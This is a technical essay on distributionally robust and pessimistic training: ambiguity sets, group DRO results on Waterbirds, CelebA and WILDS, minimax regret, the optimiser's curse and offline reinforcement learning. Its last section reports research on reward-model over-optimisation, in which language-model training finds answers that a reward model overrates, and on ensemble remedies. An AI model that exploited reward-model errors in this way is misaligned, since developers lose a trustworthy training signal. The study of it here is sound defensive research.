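The shape of the ambiguity set determines which kind of sensitivity pessimistic training reduces. For smooth f-divergences, the sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. If the set only limits how far each probability can rise, as in CVaR, and that limit is just above the original probability, the sensitivity is the mean loss minus the lowest loss. Suppose two policies each have a mean loss of 1. The first has a loss of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the second has a loss of 0.9 except for a 0.1% chance of 100.9. The second policy is more sensitive by standard deviation (about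 3.2 versus 1), but it appears less sensitive by the CVaR-style measure (0.1 versus 1) despite its rare, very large loss. A developer who chose the set for convenience could therefore end up with a model that is more exposed to the errors they fear.

Gotoh and colleagues also object to choosing the size of the set by a confidence level. A level of 95% is fixed before anyone looks at the data or the costs, so there is no reason to expect it to perform well on new cases, and in their earlier examples it could perform poorly. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, uses both the data and the costs. But it picks the set with the best average result and ignores sensitivity, so they expect it to choose too little robustness. They suggest that developers who care only about cost on new data should consider optimistic methods, though these make the expected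 cost more sensitive to errors.

The same three researchers had made a similar argument in earlier work, showing that a little pessimism reduces the variance of the cost in proportion to λ but raises its mean only in proportion to λ². Lam had replied that a deployed model handles many cases, so the variance of the cost of one case hardly affects the average. Lam also argued that the loss function should already include any dislike of variable costs.

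This reply is convincing if variance matters only as a risk in its own right, because the screening operator's cost table already includes that risk. But Gotoh and colleagues use variance to measure how much the expected cost would change if the probabilities were wrong. When the data are representative, the only error in the probabilities comes from sampling, and Lam's shortfall already includes the effect of that error on the decision. Lower sensitivity is worth more if the true distribution could differ from the estimate by more than sampling error. It can also be worthwhile if an operator has to promise that costs will stay below a certain level. Lam accepts that a reliable upper bound can be useful when the stakes are high.

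### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian operator starts with a prior distribution over the possible rates, updates it on the labels, and averages. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, one dangerous case in 1,000 gives a mean rate of

(1 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) = 0.1996%

Approval has an expected loss of 0.998, so the operator approves by a very small margin. The operator thinks there is about a 41% chance that the error rate is above the break-even point of 0.2%, but this doesn't change the decision, because the expected loss of a single approval depends only on the mean rate.

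The prior still introduces some caution, since it doubles the estimated rate. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the sample, one safe and one dangerous. If all 1,000 real cases were safe, the Bayesian operator's mean rate would be 0.0998% and the expected cost 0.499, whereas reweighting would give zero. But this result depends heavily on the imaginary cases, and a uniform prior makes little sense for an operator who already knows that danger is rare. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, adds half a safe case and half a dangerous one, which gives an expected cost of 0.75 after one dangerous case in 1,000.

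This caution fades faster with more data than the caution of a confidence bound does. With a uniform prior and 100 dangerous cases among 100,000, the expected cost is 0.505, compared with 0.59 for the binomial bound. The effect of the prior shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the width of a confidence interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A Bayesian version of Lam's theorem similarly shows that averaging over the posterior (the updated distribution) performs the same as ordinary estimation in large samples.

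### Adding ambiguity aversion to the posterior

Some operators may not want to treat their posterior as if it were a known probability, since it depends partly on a prior they chose. Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, turn this reluctance into a training objective. It applies Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth model to a posterior over data distributions, and trains a model to minimise

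the posterior average of φ(expected loss under P)

where P is a possible data distribution and φ is increasing and convex. Without φ, this is the ordinary Bayesian objective.

The posterior comes from a Dirichlet process, a prior over whole probability distributions. The developer supplies a guess at the data distribution and says how many examples the guess is worth. If it is worth m examples, the average distribution after seeing n real ones is

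n/(n + m) × observed distribution + m/(n + m) × prior guess

The uniform prior in the screening example is a special case in which the guess is an even chance of danger and m is 2. Outcomes missing from the sample keep some weight as long as the guess includes them. The guess acts as a regulariser even without φ. For example, in linear regression with squared loss, a standard normal guess gives ridge regression.

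Bariletto and Ho mostly use φ(t) = β × exp(t/β) − β. This works like Hansen and Sargent's entropy penalty on the prior, with β in place of θ, except that the penalty applies to the posterior.

In the screening example, the entropy form of the score can be compared directly with the cost of referral. With a uniform prior, one dangerous case in 1,000 and β equal to 1, approval scores 1.38 and the operator refers. The operator would also refer at any other β below about 124, because the Bayesian average was so close to 1. With 100 dangerous cases in 100,000 and the same β of 1, approval scores 0.51 and the operator approves. The posterior has narrowed around 0.1%, so little ambiguity remains for the operator to be averse to.

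Bariletto and Ho prove that if β also grows as data accumulate, the trained model's expected loss approaches the lowest achievable. They tested the method on simulated and real data. The simulations included a regression with 100 observations and 90 features, only five of which mattered, and the estimation of a mean from 13 observations, three of them outliers. Samples this small lie well outside the conditions of Lam's theorem. The method performed well on average and, above all, its results varied less from sample to sample.

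The simulations compared the method with a version that used the prior but not φ, so they give some evidence that ambiguity aversion itself helped. The method also did better on average and varied less on real data sets covering diabetes, wine quality and liver disorders. But on those data sets Bariletto and Ho compared it only with unregularised regression and with LASSO, a standard penalty that favours models with few features, so the improvements could come from the prior guess, the ambiguity aversion or both. Bariletto and colleagues later added a step that filters out badly fitting observations during training, to make the method more robust to outliers. The 2024 tests all used small statistical models, and Bariletto and Ho left deep learning to future work.

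## Training data that do not represent deployment

Suppose the operator now has 100,000 labelled cases, of which 100 are dangerous. The rate of dangerous cases in the sampled population is close to 0.1%, so approval has an expected loss of about 0.5. But an older filter may have removed two out of every three dangerous cases before sampling. If the new model is deployed without that filter, the rate in deployment will be about 0.3%, and the expected loss from approval will be about 1.5.

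More labels from the same source can't show whether the data were filtered, because the sample would look the same either way. An operator who triples the 95% bound on the sampled rate gets a worst-case cost of 1.77. Further labels bring this down towards 1.5 but never below it. The factor of three has to come from evidence outside the sample, such as records of how the filter worked, the spread of rates at earlier sites, or labelled cases from the place of use.

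Unrepresentative training data are closer to Ellsberg's urn than sampling error is, because the operator has drawn 100,000 balls from one urn and must bet on another that somebody else filled. Lam's theorem assumes that the two urns are the same, so it is no longer a reason to prefer ordinary training, and a model whose expected cost is less sensitive to errors in the probabilities becomes more valuable. But a confidence level describes only the first urn, so it can't determine the ambiguity set, and the developer has to state how the second urn might differ.

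### An unknown base rate

The simplest assumption is that only the base rate changes, meaning the share π of cases that are dangerous. Dangerous cases still look like the dangerous cases in the data, and safe ones like the safe ones. A model then has a fixed expected cost R₀ per safe case and R₁ per dangerous case, and its overall expected cost is

(1 − π) × R₀ + π × R₁

This expected cost is linear in π, so if π could be anything from 0 to 1, its highest value would be the larger of R₀ and R₁. A developer who can lower one by raising the other, by moving the threshold for referral, should therefore reduce the larger until the two are equal. The result is the minimax classifier, whose expected cost is the same at every base rate. It also minimises expected cost at the least favourable base rate, which is the one where the lowest achievable expected cost is highest.

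With the usual cost table, the two costs are equal only if the model refers everything, because a dangerous case always costs at least 1 and a safe case at most 1. For a less extreme example, suppose referring a dangerous case costs nothing, since an expert would have had to handle it anyway. The operator can choose among five thresholds.

| Safe cases referred | Dangerous cases missed | Cost per safe case | Cost per dangerous case | Expected cost at a 0.1% base rate |
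|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 2% | 0.20 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.2% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.12% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The minimax classifier refers 60% of safe cases. At the sampled base rate, its expected loss is six times that of the first option, and ordinary training would select it only if between 33% and 40% of cases were dangerous. An operator who is sure that at most 0.3% of cases are dangerous can evaluate every option at 0.3% instead, and would still choose the first option.

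Narrowing the range of base rates doesn't help if something else changes. If dangerous cases are harder to recognise at a new hospital, R₁ rises, and the classifier's expected loss is no longer the same at every base rate.

### Bounded ratios, known groups and distances

A developer who can't say which cases will become more common can limit how much more common any of them may become:

probability of a case in use ≤ B × its probability in the training data

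With B equal to 3, the worst case is the CVaR over the worst third of cases, which gives approval the cost of 1.5 above. This set has two weaknesses. The opponent can gather any hard cases into the worst third, even if no real hospital would see that combination. As with relative entropy, the opponent also cannot add a kind of danger that is absent from the data.

Developers can rule out many implausible combinations if they know which groups the data contain. Group DRO does this with the kind of opponent that Hu and colleagues proposed, who can reweight only whole groups, and allows any mixture of them. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so the worst case is

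the maximum, over groups g, of the expected loss in group g

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, chose groups because, they argued, using broader sets can lead to training for implausible distributions. A change in group shares affects the average loss only if the groups' losses differ. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the effect depends on the size and direction of the change and on the differences between the groups' expected losses. With two groups, the effect is the change in share times the difference in loss. Moving a tenth of cases from a group with a loss of 0.2 to one with a loss of 0.6 raises the average loss by 0.04. Group DRO does not protect against changes within a group or against groups missing from the training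 data.

Wasserstein distance, which can cover cases that nobody has seen, has this exact definition:

W(P, Q) = the minimum, over ways of moving P onto Q, of the average distance moved

If turning a safe case into a dangerous one counts as a distance of 1, a radius of 0.002 lets the opponent raise the rate of danger from 0.1% to 0.3%. The opponent could also raise a rate of zero to 0.2%, which no bounded ratio would allow. The weakness is that somebody has to choose how to measure distance. If the developer treats a change of label as infinitely far and lets only the inputs move, the worst-case loss from approving everything stays at 0.5 at any radius, because the loss from approval doesn't depend on the inputs.

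Older ambiguity sets fix only a few summary statistics, such as the mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share those statistics, so these sets always include distributions that ample data would rule out.

### Two ambiguity sets with opposite advice

The choice of set can change both how cautious a model is and in which direction. In a hypothetical example, a model handles cases from two equally large hospitals, A and B, but can't tell which hospital a case comes from. Hospital A has many safe cases that look suspicious. The operator can choose among three thresholds, and the table splits the loss per case at each hospital into referrals and missed dangers.

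| Threshold | Hospital A | Hospital B | Average cost | Average if danger triples | Cost at the worse hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few referrals | 0.20 + 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 0.34 + 0.05 | 0.12 + 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Many referrals | 0.42 + 0 | 0.16 + 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

Ordinary training chooses the medium threshold. An operator who fears that danger will be three times as common in deployment triples the cost of missed dangers (ignoring a tiny change in referrals) and switches to many referrals. An operator who fears that nearly all future cases will come from hospital A uses the last column and switches to few referrals, because needless referrals are the main problem there. Both operators use DRO on the same data and cost table, so a developer who asks for "more robustness" without naming the change they fear could get either many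 referrals or few.

### Group DRO and perfectly fitted training data

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on neural networks whose training data contained known misleading patterns. In their Waterbirds images, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. A network can score well on average by recognising the background. In the CelebA photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair, blond men are the rare group. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

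Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss. The second multiplies each group's weight by exp(step size × the group's loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1, which shifts weight toward the groups with the highest loss.

Like the reweighting of single examples, this method can fail when a large network fits all its training data. The training loss is then zero in every group, even if the network fails on new members of the rare one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either by penalizing large parameters, sometimes at a thousand or more times the usual strength, or by ending training early. Some training loss then remains, and group DRO affects how it is distributed among the groups.

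The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, first with standard settings and then with the best settings found for each method. "Fixed reweighting" means sampling every group equally often.

| | Ordinary, standard | Group DRO, standard | Ordinary, best | Fixed reweighting, best | Group DRO, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
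| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO helped clearly only on Waterbirds. With the best settings, it raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image sets, though, fixed reweighting achieved most of the improvement without any worst-case calculation, so much of the benefit there came from knowing the groups and giving the rare ones more weight. The worst-case calculation was essential only on MultiNLI, because equal sampling gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little.

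Because networks generalise less well to small groups, Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. In one Waterbirds test, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Taking the maximum loss over groups guards against a change in their shares, and the added term guards against the uncertainty that comes from small samples.

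### Benchmarks of real shifts

Sagawa and colleagues tested changes that their groups described exactly, but deployment often brings changes that the chosen groups don't capture. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten data sets with realistic shifts, such as new hospitals, new camera locations and later years. Group DRO beat ordinary training on only one of them. Four of the results follow, each using its data set's own performance measure, where higher is better.

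| Task | What changes | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | Shares of demographic groups | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Detecting tumours | A new hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Identifying animals | New camera locations | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Classifying land use | Later years, and shares of regions | 32.3 | 30.8 |

The successful case was the one where the training data already contained the groups that mattered. For tumours, group DRO gives extra weight to whichever training hospital has the highest loss, and there is no particular reason for the new hospital to resemble that one. (The tumour results also varied by about 7 points between runs, so the small difference there means little.)

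The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change between training and deployment. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 169 pairs of training and target populations from WhyShift, a benchmark built from tables of economic and traffic records. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in every pair. In 87.2% of the pairs, more than half of the fall came from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes rather than in the mix of inputs. They suspected that the inputs lacked relevant information. An income classifier trained in California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, but only 2.1 points once they added a measure of English proficiency to its inputs. The same addition made no significant difference in South Dakota.

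DRO did well in some of the settings that Liu and colleagues examined in detail and badly in others. It improved notably when they used data from the target population to tune it. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025) expands that study to 172 pairs and 45 methods. It finds that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and the tuning matter more than the ambiguity set or its radius. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) likewise suggests that better accuracy on the original population is likely to improve accuracy elsewhere.

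These comparisons are evidence against using DRO by default, but they don't cover the case where a developer has good outside information about the coming change. Liu and colleagues also found that a few hundred labels from the target population helped, especially when they came from the region of inputs where the relation had changed most. For the screening operator, collecting labels from the new site may be more worthwhile than building a more elaborate ambiguity set.

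### Later work on groups

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that the choice of groups matters more than pessimism in general. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports tests on census data with a shift in education.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55% | 8% |
| DRO without groups | 52% | 3% |
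| Group DRO | 70% | 56% |
| Group DRO that also allows changes within groups | 71% | 61% |

DRO without groups was worse than no pessimism. The last method's advantage over plain group DRO is about as large as the variation between runs. Changes within groups can still greatly reduce accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one competing method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of CelebA's minority group was altered. On the original data, that method had done slightly better than the paper's own.

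Finer groups can make training worse, even though they let the opponent describe more changes. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) reports that at one setting on cell images, DRO scored 52.5% when the groups were cell lines and 42.3% when they were the plates that held the cells. The paper attributes the lower score to very fine groups fragmenting the training.

Improving accuracy for a minority can also reduce it for the majority. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected misleading patterns better than a method that relies on a small subset of the data, though it took longer to train. On one artificial data set, group DRO raised the share of minority cases classified correctly from almost none to about half, but reduced accuracy for the majority groups.

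### Data mixtures and preference training

Developers of language models use group DRO to decide how much of each kind of text to train on. DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) trains a small trial model with group DRO, using domains of text as the groups. According to *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025), the resulting weights determine how often each domain appears in the training data of a larger model. *GRAPE* (2025) extends the idea to several target tasks and prioritizes the tasks that improve most slowly. Here the maximum serves mainly to balance competing goals, which a developer could want to do even with no doubt about which text the model will receive.

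Noisy losses make the weights hard to stabilize. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), DoReMi's weights can oscillate so much that finding a stable mixture may require processing much of the training text.

Group DRO can also help when developers fine-tune a large model. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that standard DRO produced lower group losses than ordinary fine-tuning in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available language model. Changing how the method sets its weights, by limiting them and increasing them only for groups with excess loss, cut the loss per group by a further 34.4% on average.

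Preference training has its own version of the second urn. Developers show people or other models two answers, record which one they prefer, and train the language model to favour it. Later users may have different preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss on a pair is

ln(1 + exp(−m))

where m is the margin by which training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, let an opponent change the whole distribution of questions, answers and preferences, within a limit set by relative entropy or Wasserstein distance. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on one reward model's preferences, evaluated them on different reward objectives, and found that the robust versions consistently did better. Changing the reward objective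 is a controlled test of a shift in preferences, but it may not resemble the differences between groups of people.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues for a narrower set, in which the opponent can change the recorded preferences but not the questions or answers, because more data are unlikely to settle what people prefer. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, instead give the opponent separate limits for changing the shares of groups, the questions within each group and the preferences. They report results as good as or better than those of earlier methods. Their bound on the error depends on the smallest group, and halving it requires 16 times as many examples from that group.

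The part of Jian and Yang's method that deals with preferences is easy to work out. Suppose the opponent can reverse each preference with a probability of up to ρ. A reversal changes the loss from ln(1 + exp(−m)) to ln(1 + exp(m)), which is an increase of exactly m. When m is positive, the worst-case loss is therefore

ln(1 + exp(−m)) + ρ × m

With ρ at 0.1, this loss is lowest when m is about 2.2, or 90% confidence in the recorded preference. Ordinary DPO always rewards a larger margin. So this kind of pessimism makes the model less confident in every recorded preference, whereas reweighting focuses training on the pairs that the model fits worst.

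### Mislabelled data and outliers

Concentrating on the worst-fitted examples is harmful if their labels are wrong. Suppose an expert mistakenly marks a safe case as dangerous, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.01%. The logistic loss is then 9.2, compared with 0.7 for a borderline case at 50%. An opponent with a relative-entropy penalty and a θ of 2 gives the mislabelled case about 70 times the weight of the borderline one, although only the borderline case contains useful information.

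Under distribution shift, the data under-represent some cases that occur in deployment, so training should give those cases more weight. Bad labels need the opposite correction, because they put cases in the data that won't occur in deployment. Kuhn and colleagues note that planning for the best distribution in an ambiguity set, instead of the worst, recovers many of the estimators that statisticians use against outliers.

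One remedy is to discard some of the highest-loss examples before calculating the worst case. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes DORO, a 2021 method that does this. The paper also points to statistical tools that limit the influence of extreme values, such as median-of-means, which averages the data in blocks and takes the median of those averages.

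These remedies are dangerous when real disasters are rare. A policy of approving everything has its highest losses on the 100 dangerous cases among the 100,000. Discarding the highest 0.1% of losses removes all 100 and reduces the estimated loss from approval to zero. Median-of-means with blocks of 100 cases also gives an estimate of zero, because about 90% of the blocks contain no dangerous cases.

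Other remedies leave the examples in place. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that group DRO is very sensitive to noisy minority examples early in training, and its method keeps the group weights equal until the classifier has stabilised. STaR-DRO's limits on the weights also reduce the damage a noisy group can do. But a high loss is not enough to tell whether a case is a rare danger or a labelling mistake. An operator with 100 cases marked as dangerous can have experts recheck them all, which is much less work than labelling 100,000.

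### Minimax regret

Some cases are hard for every model. If one hospital's scans are so blurred that no model could read them, group DRO devotes its effort to that hospital, even though the effort achieves little. Minimax regret avoids this by comparing each model with the best one available under the same distribution:

regret of a model under P = its expected loss under P − the lowest expected loss that any available model has under P

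The developer chooses the model with the lowest maximum regret over the ambiguity set. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) cites a 2007 paper by Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro that applied this criterion to classifiers when the class proportions are not known precisely.

Suppose the screening operator's source could understate the rate of danger by a factor of three or overstate it by a factor of two. The rate in deployment is then between 0.05% and 0.3%.

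| Decision | Regret at 0.05% | Regret at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 0.50 |
| Refer | 0.75 | 0 |
| Approve a random 60% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under maxmin, only the top of the range matters, and the decision is to refer. Under minimax regret, the decision is to approve if all cases must be treated alike, and otherwise to approve a random 60%. Minimax regret includes the loss from needless caution, so the operator has to justify the lower end of the range as well as the upper.

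Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example of how noise leads DRO to a poor prediction. A model predicts a number, and its loss is the squared error. Under the first distribution the number is always 0.1, and under the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Prediction | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Highest loss | Highest regret |
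|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses 0.6, while minimax regret chooses 0.3. Compared with 0.3, choosing 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.03 under the noisy distribution, where no choice can bring the loss below 0.25, but raises it by 0.21 under the other distribution.

The two rules agree if the lowest achievable loss is the same under every distribution, because subtracting a constant changes no ranking. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) makes a similar assumption, that every environment has the same amount of noise, and also assumes the same distribution of inputs. It then proves that the highest expected loss over the training environments is an upper bound on the expected loss in new environments whose input–output relation is a weighted average of those seen in training.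 DoReMi already uses a kind of regret, since it compares each domain's loss with that of a reference model, which need not be the best available.

Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case where DRO arguably chooses better. Three models have these losses, where ε is a tiny positive number:

| Model | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
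| 3 | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 |

Model 3 is almost as good as model 2 under the first distribution and far better under the second. DRO selects model 3, but minimax regret selects model 2. Model 3's regret under the first distribution is 0.5 + ε, slightly above model 2's highest regret of 0.5, because it is measured against model 1's perfect score, which might be due to overfitting. Without model 1, minimax regret would select model 3. So a model that neither rule selects can change which of the others minimax regret selects.

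Agarwal and Zhang prove that when the probability ratio is bounded by B, their trained model's highest regret exceeds the lowest achievable by at most an amount proportional to B/√n, where n is the sample size. Raising B from 1 to 3 therefore requires about nine times as much data for the same guarantee. The method also has to find the best model for every distribution in the set, and its computing time grows with n².

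*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies how minimax regret affects someone who learns from data of unknown quality. The learner uses a series of signals to judge which of two hypotheses is true. Each signal is correct with the same unknown probability, between 50% and 100%. Under maxmin, the learner plans for the worst case, in which the signals are correct only half the time, and therefore ignores them. Minimax regret also counts the loss from missing useful evidence, so ignoring the signals is no longer safe. After one signal, a learner who started at 50% should move to 75% confidence in the hypothesis it supports.

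As the number of signals n grows, the opponent mixes worthless signals with ones that are correct with a probability of about 0.5 + 0.8/√n, which is 58% for 100 signals. The quality falls just fast enough to offset the extra data, so the robust learner's worst-case regret never disappears. If the signals have a fixed accuracy above 50%, the robust learner still finds the truth, but more slowly than an informed learner who knows that accuracy. The informed learner's error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−c × n), while the robust learner's shrinks like exp(−C × √n), where c and C are constants that depend on the accuracy. Quadrupling the data therefore quadruples the exponent in the informed learner's rate but only doubles the one in the robust learner's.

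Che and colleagues exclude signals that are wrong more often than right, so their learner can rely on the evidence to point in the correct direction on average. The screening operator can't rely on this, because at a true rate of 0.3%, the old filter makes approval look better even though referral is better.

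## Optimising against estimates that contain errors

A developer who picks the option with the highest estimated value from many will usually overestimate that option's value, even if every estimate is unbiased and the data come from the right distribution. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. It is a reason for pessimism even for people who don't mind unknown odds and care only about expected loss.

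### The best of many estimates

Suppose a developer tests 100 equally good models, and each measured score is the true score plus independent normal noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that all 100 errors are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. The largest error therefore has a median of 2.46, and its mean is 2.51. The highest-scoring model looks, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is, even though each measurement is unbiased. The mean largest error is 0.85 with three models and about 3.9 with 10,000.

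Real differences between the options weaken the effect. Smith and Winkler's correction to their paper (2007) gives these results for three options, in standard deviations of the noise:

| Gap between true values | Expected overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The developer with 100 equally good models can subtract 2.5 from the winner's score to get an unbiased forecast. But subtracting 2.5 from every score doesn't change the ranking, so the developer picks the same model and expects less of it. Pessimism can change the choice only if it lowers some estimates more than others, which is usually done because the estimates differ in precision.

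Suppose one option is worth 1 and the developer has tried it 100 times, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.1. Another 99 options are worth 0, and the developer has tried each once, so their estimates each have a standard error of 1. The highest of those 99 estimates will be about 2.5, so a developer who picks the option with the highest estimate will almost never pick the good one. Subtracting three standard errors from each estimate lowers the good option's estimate to about 0.7 and the highest of the others to about −0.5, so the developer then picks the good option about 99% of the time.

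### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, estimates normally differ in precision. A reinforcement learner chooses a series of actions to collect as much reward as possible. An offline learner works from a fixed record of somebody else's actions, which may contain thousands of examples of one action and a single example of another. Unlike the infra-Bayesian agents in the bandit tests, it can't try a promising action to see whether the estimate was a fluke.

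Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse a method that subtracts a penalty from each estimate. For a task with H steps, it works backwards:

1. Set the value of everything after the last step to zero.
2. For the current step, use the data to estimate each action's immediate reward plus the value, already calculated, of the situation it leads to.
3. Subtract a penalty large enough that, with high probability, every estimate in the whole task is within its penalty of the quantity it estimates.
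4. Replace any result outside the possible range with the nearest possible value.
5. In each situation, choose the action with the highest penalised value, record that value, and move back one step.

If the data simply count how often each action occurred in each situation, the penalty is β/√(N + 1), where N is the count and β sets the confidence level. Whenever the penalties are large enough,

shortfall from the best policy ≤ 2 × expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's path

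For a single decision, the proof is short. The chosen option is worth at least its penalised estimate, which is at least as high as the best option's because the learner chose the highest. The best option's penalised estimate is at most two penalties below its true value, so the chosen option falls short of the best by no more than that. In the example with 100 options, the good option's penalty is 0.3, so the shortfall is at most 0.6 if every estimate is within three standard errors of the true value. Every other option falls short by 1, so the learner must then have picked the good one.

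The guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the best policy's path, even though the learner doesn't know that path. If a task has ten steps and the data contain the best action 400 times at each, the shortfall is at most about β, however rarely the other actions occur. Without the penalty, a lucky result from any of those rare actions could mislead the learner. Jin and colleagues also prove that, for problems with a linear structure, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor that depends mainly on the number of features and steps. They assume the data come from the environment in which the policy will act, so the penalty offers no protection if that environment has changed.

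### Neutral and optimistic rules

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied the single-decision problem and found less support for pessimism. They compared rules that add a multiple of 1/√N to each option's estimate, where N is the number of times that option appears in the data. The multiple is negative for a pessimist, zero for a neutral learner and positive for an optimist. If the multiple is within a suitable range, the rule's worst-case regret is within about a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any method can achieve.

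For example, a pessimist and an optimist might choose between two options whose true values differ by 1. The estimate of one option's value has a standard error of 0.1, and the estimate of the other's has a standard error of 1. The pessimist subtracts three standard errors from each estimate, and the optimist adds three.

| Rule | Regret if the well-tried option is better | Regret if the barely tried option is better | Worst regret | Worst regret relative to the better option's standard error |
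|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Neutral | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Optimistic | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 9.5 |

The neutral rule has the smallest worst-case regret of the three here. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable regret on every problem. A rule that does well on one problem can do arbitrarily worse than other rules on a different one.

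They therefore propose a further criterion, which divides the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value even when that option is known. The last column of the table approximates this ratio. The pessimistic rule's ratio grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the sample size, while the ratios of the neutral and optimistic rules can grow faster. This agrees with the result of Jin and colleagues, whose guarantee also depends on how well the data cover the best policy.

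Under this criterion, missing a good option counts less against a learner if the data barely cover that option. That is reasonable if the data come from competent people, who will often have chosen good actions. It is much less reasonable if the data come from people who avoided the best action out of habit.

Xiao and colleagues also give a counting argument. For the optimistic rule to do better, the data must cover all the bad options well and all the good ones poorly. With two options, this is as likely as the reverse. With ten options, of which a random five are well covered, the bound for the pessimistic rule is better than the bound for the optimistic one at least 99.6% of the time. In simulations, the pessimistic rule was best on a growing share of problems as the number of options rose.

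### Reward models

Developers train many language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The reward model learns from people's recorded preferences, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies the central difficulty as estimating an objective from data and then optimising it. A language model can produce so many different answers that optimisation tends to find ones the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when the scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

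The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is a case of the optimiser's curse with n options, except that the errors in the scores are often largest for unusual answers.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested an early remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then scored each answer by the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some runs they mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons.

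In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy. All three rules still beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, so averaging accounted for much of the benefit. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty on the language model's relative entropy from its starting point.

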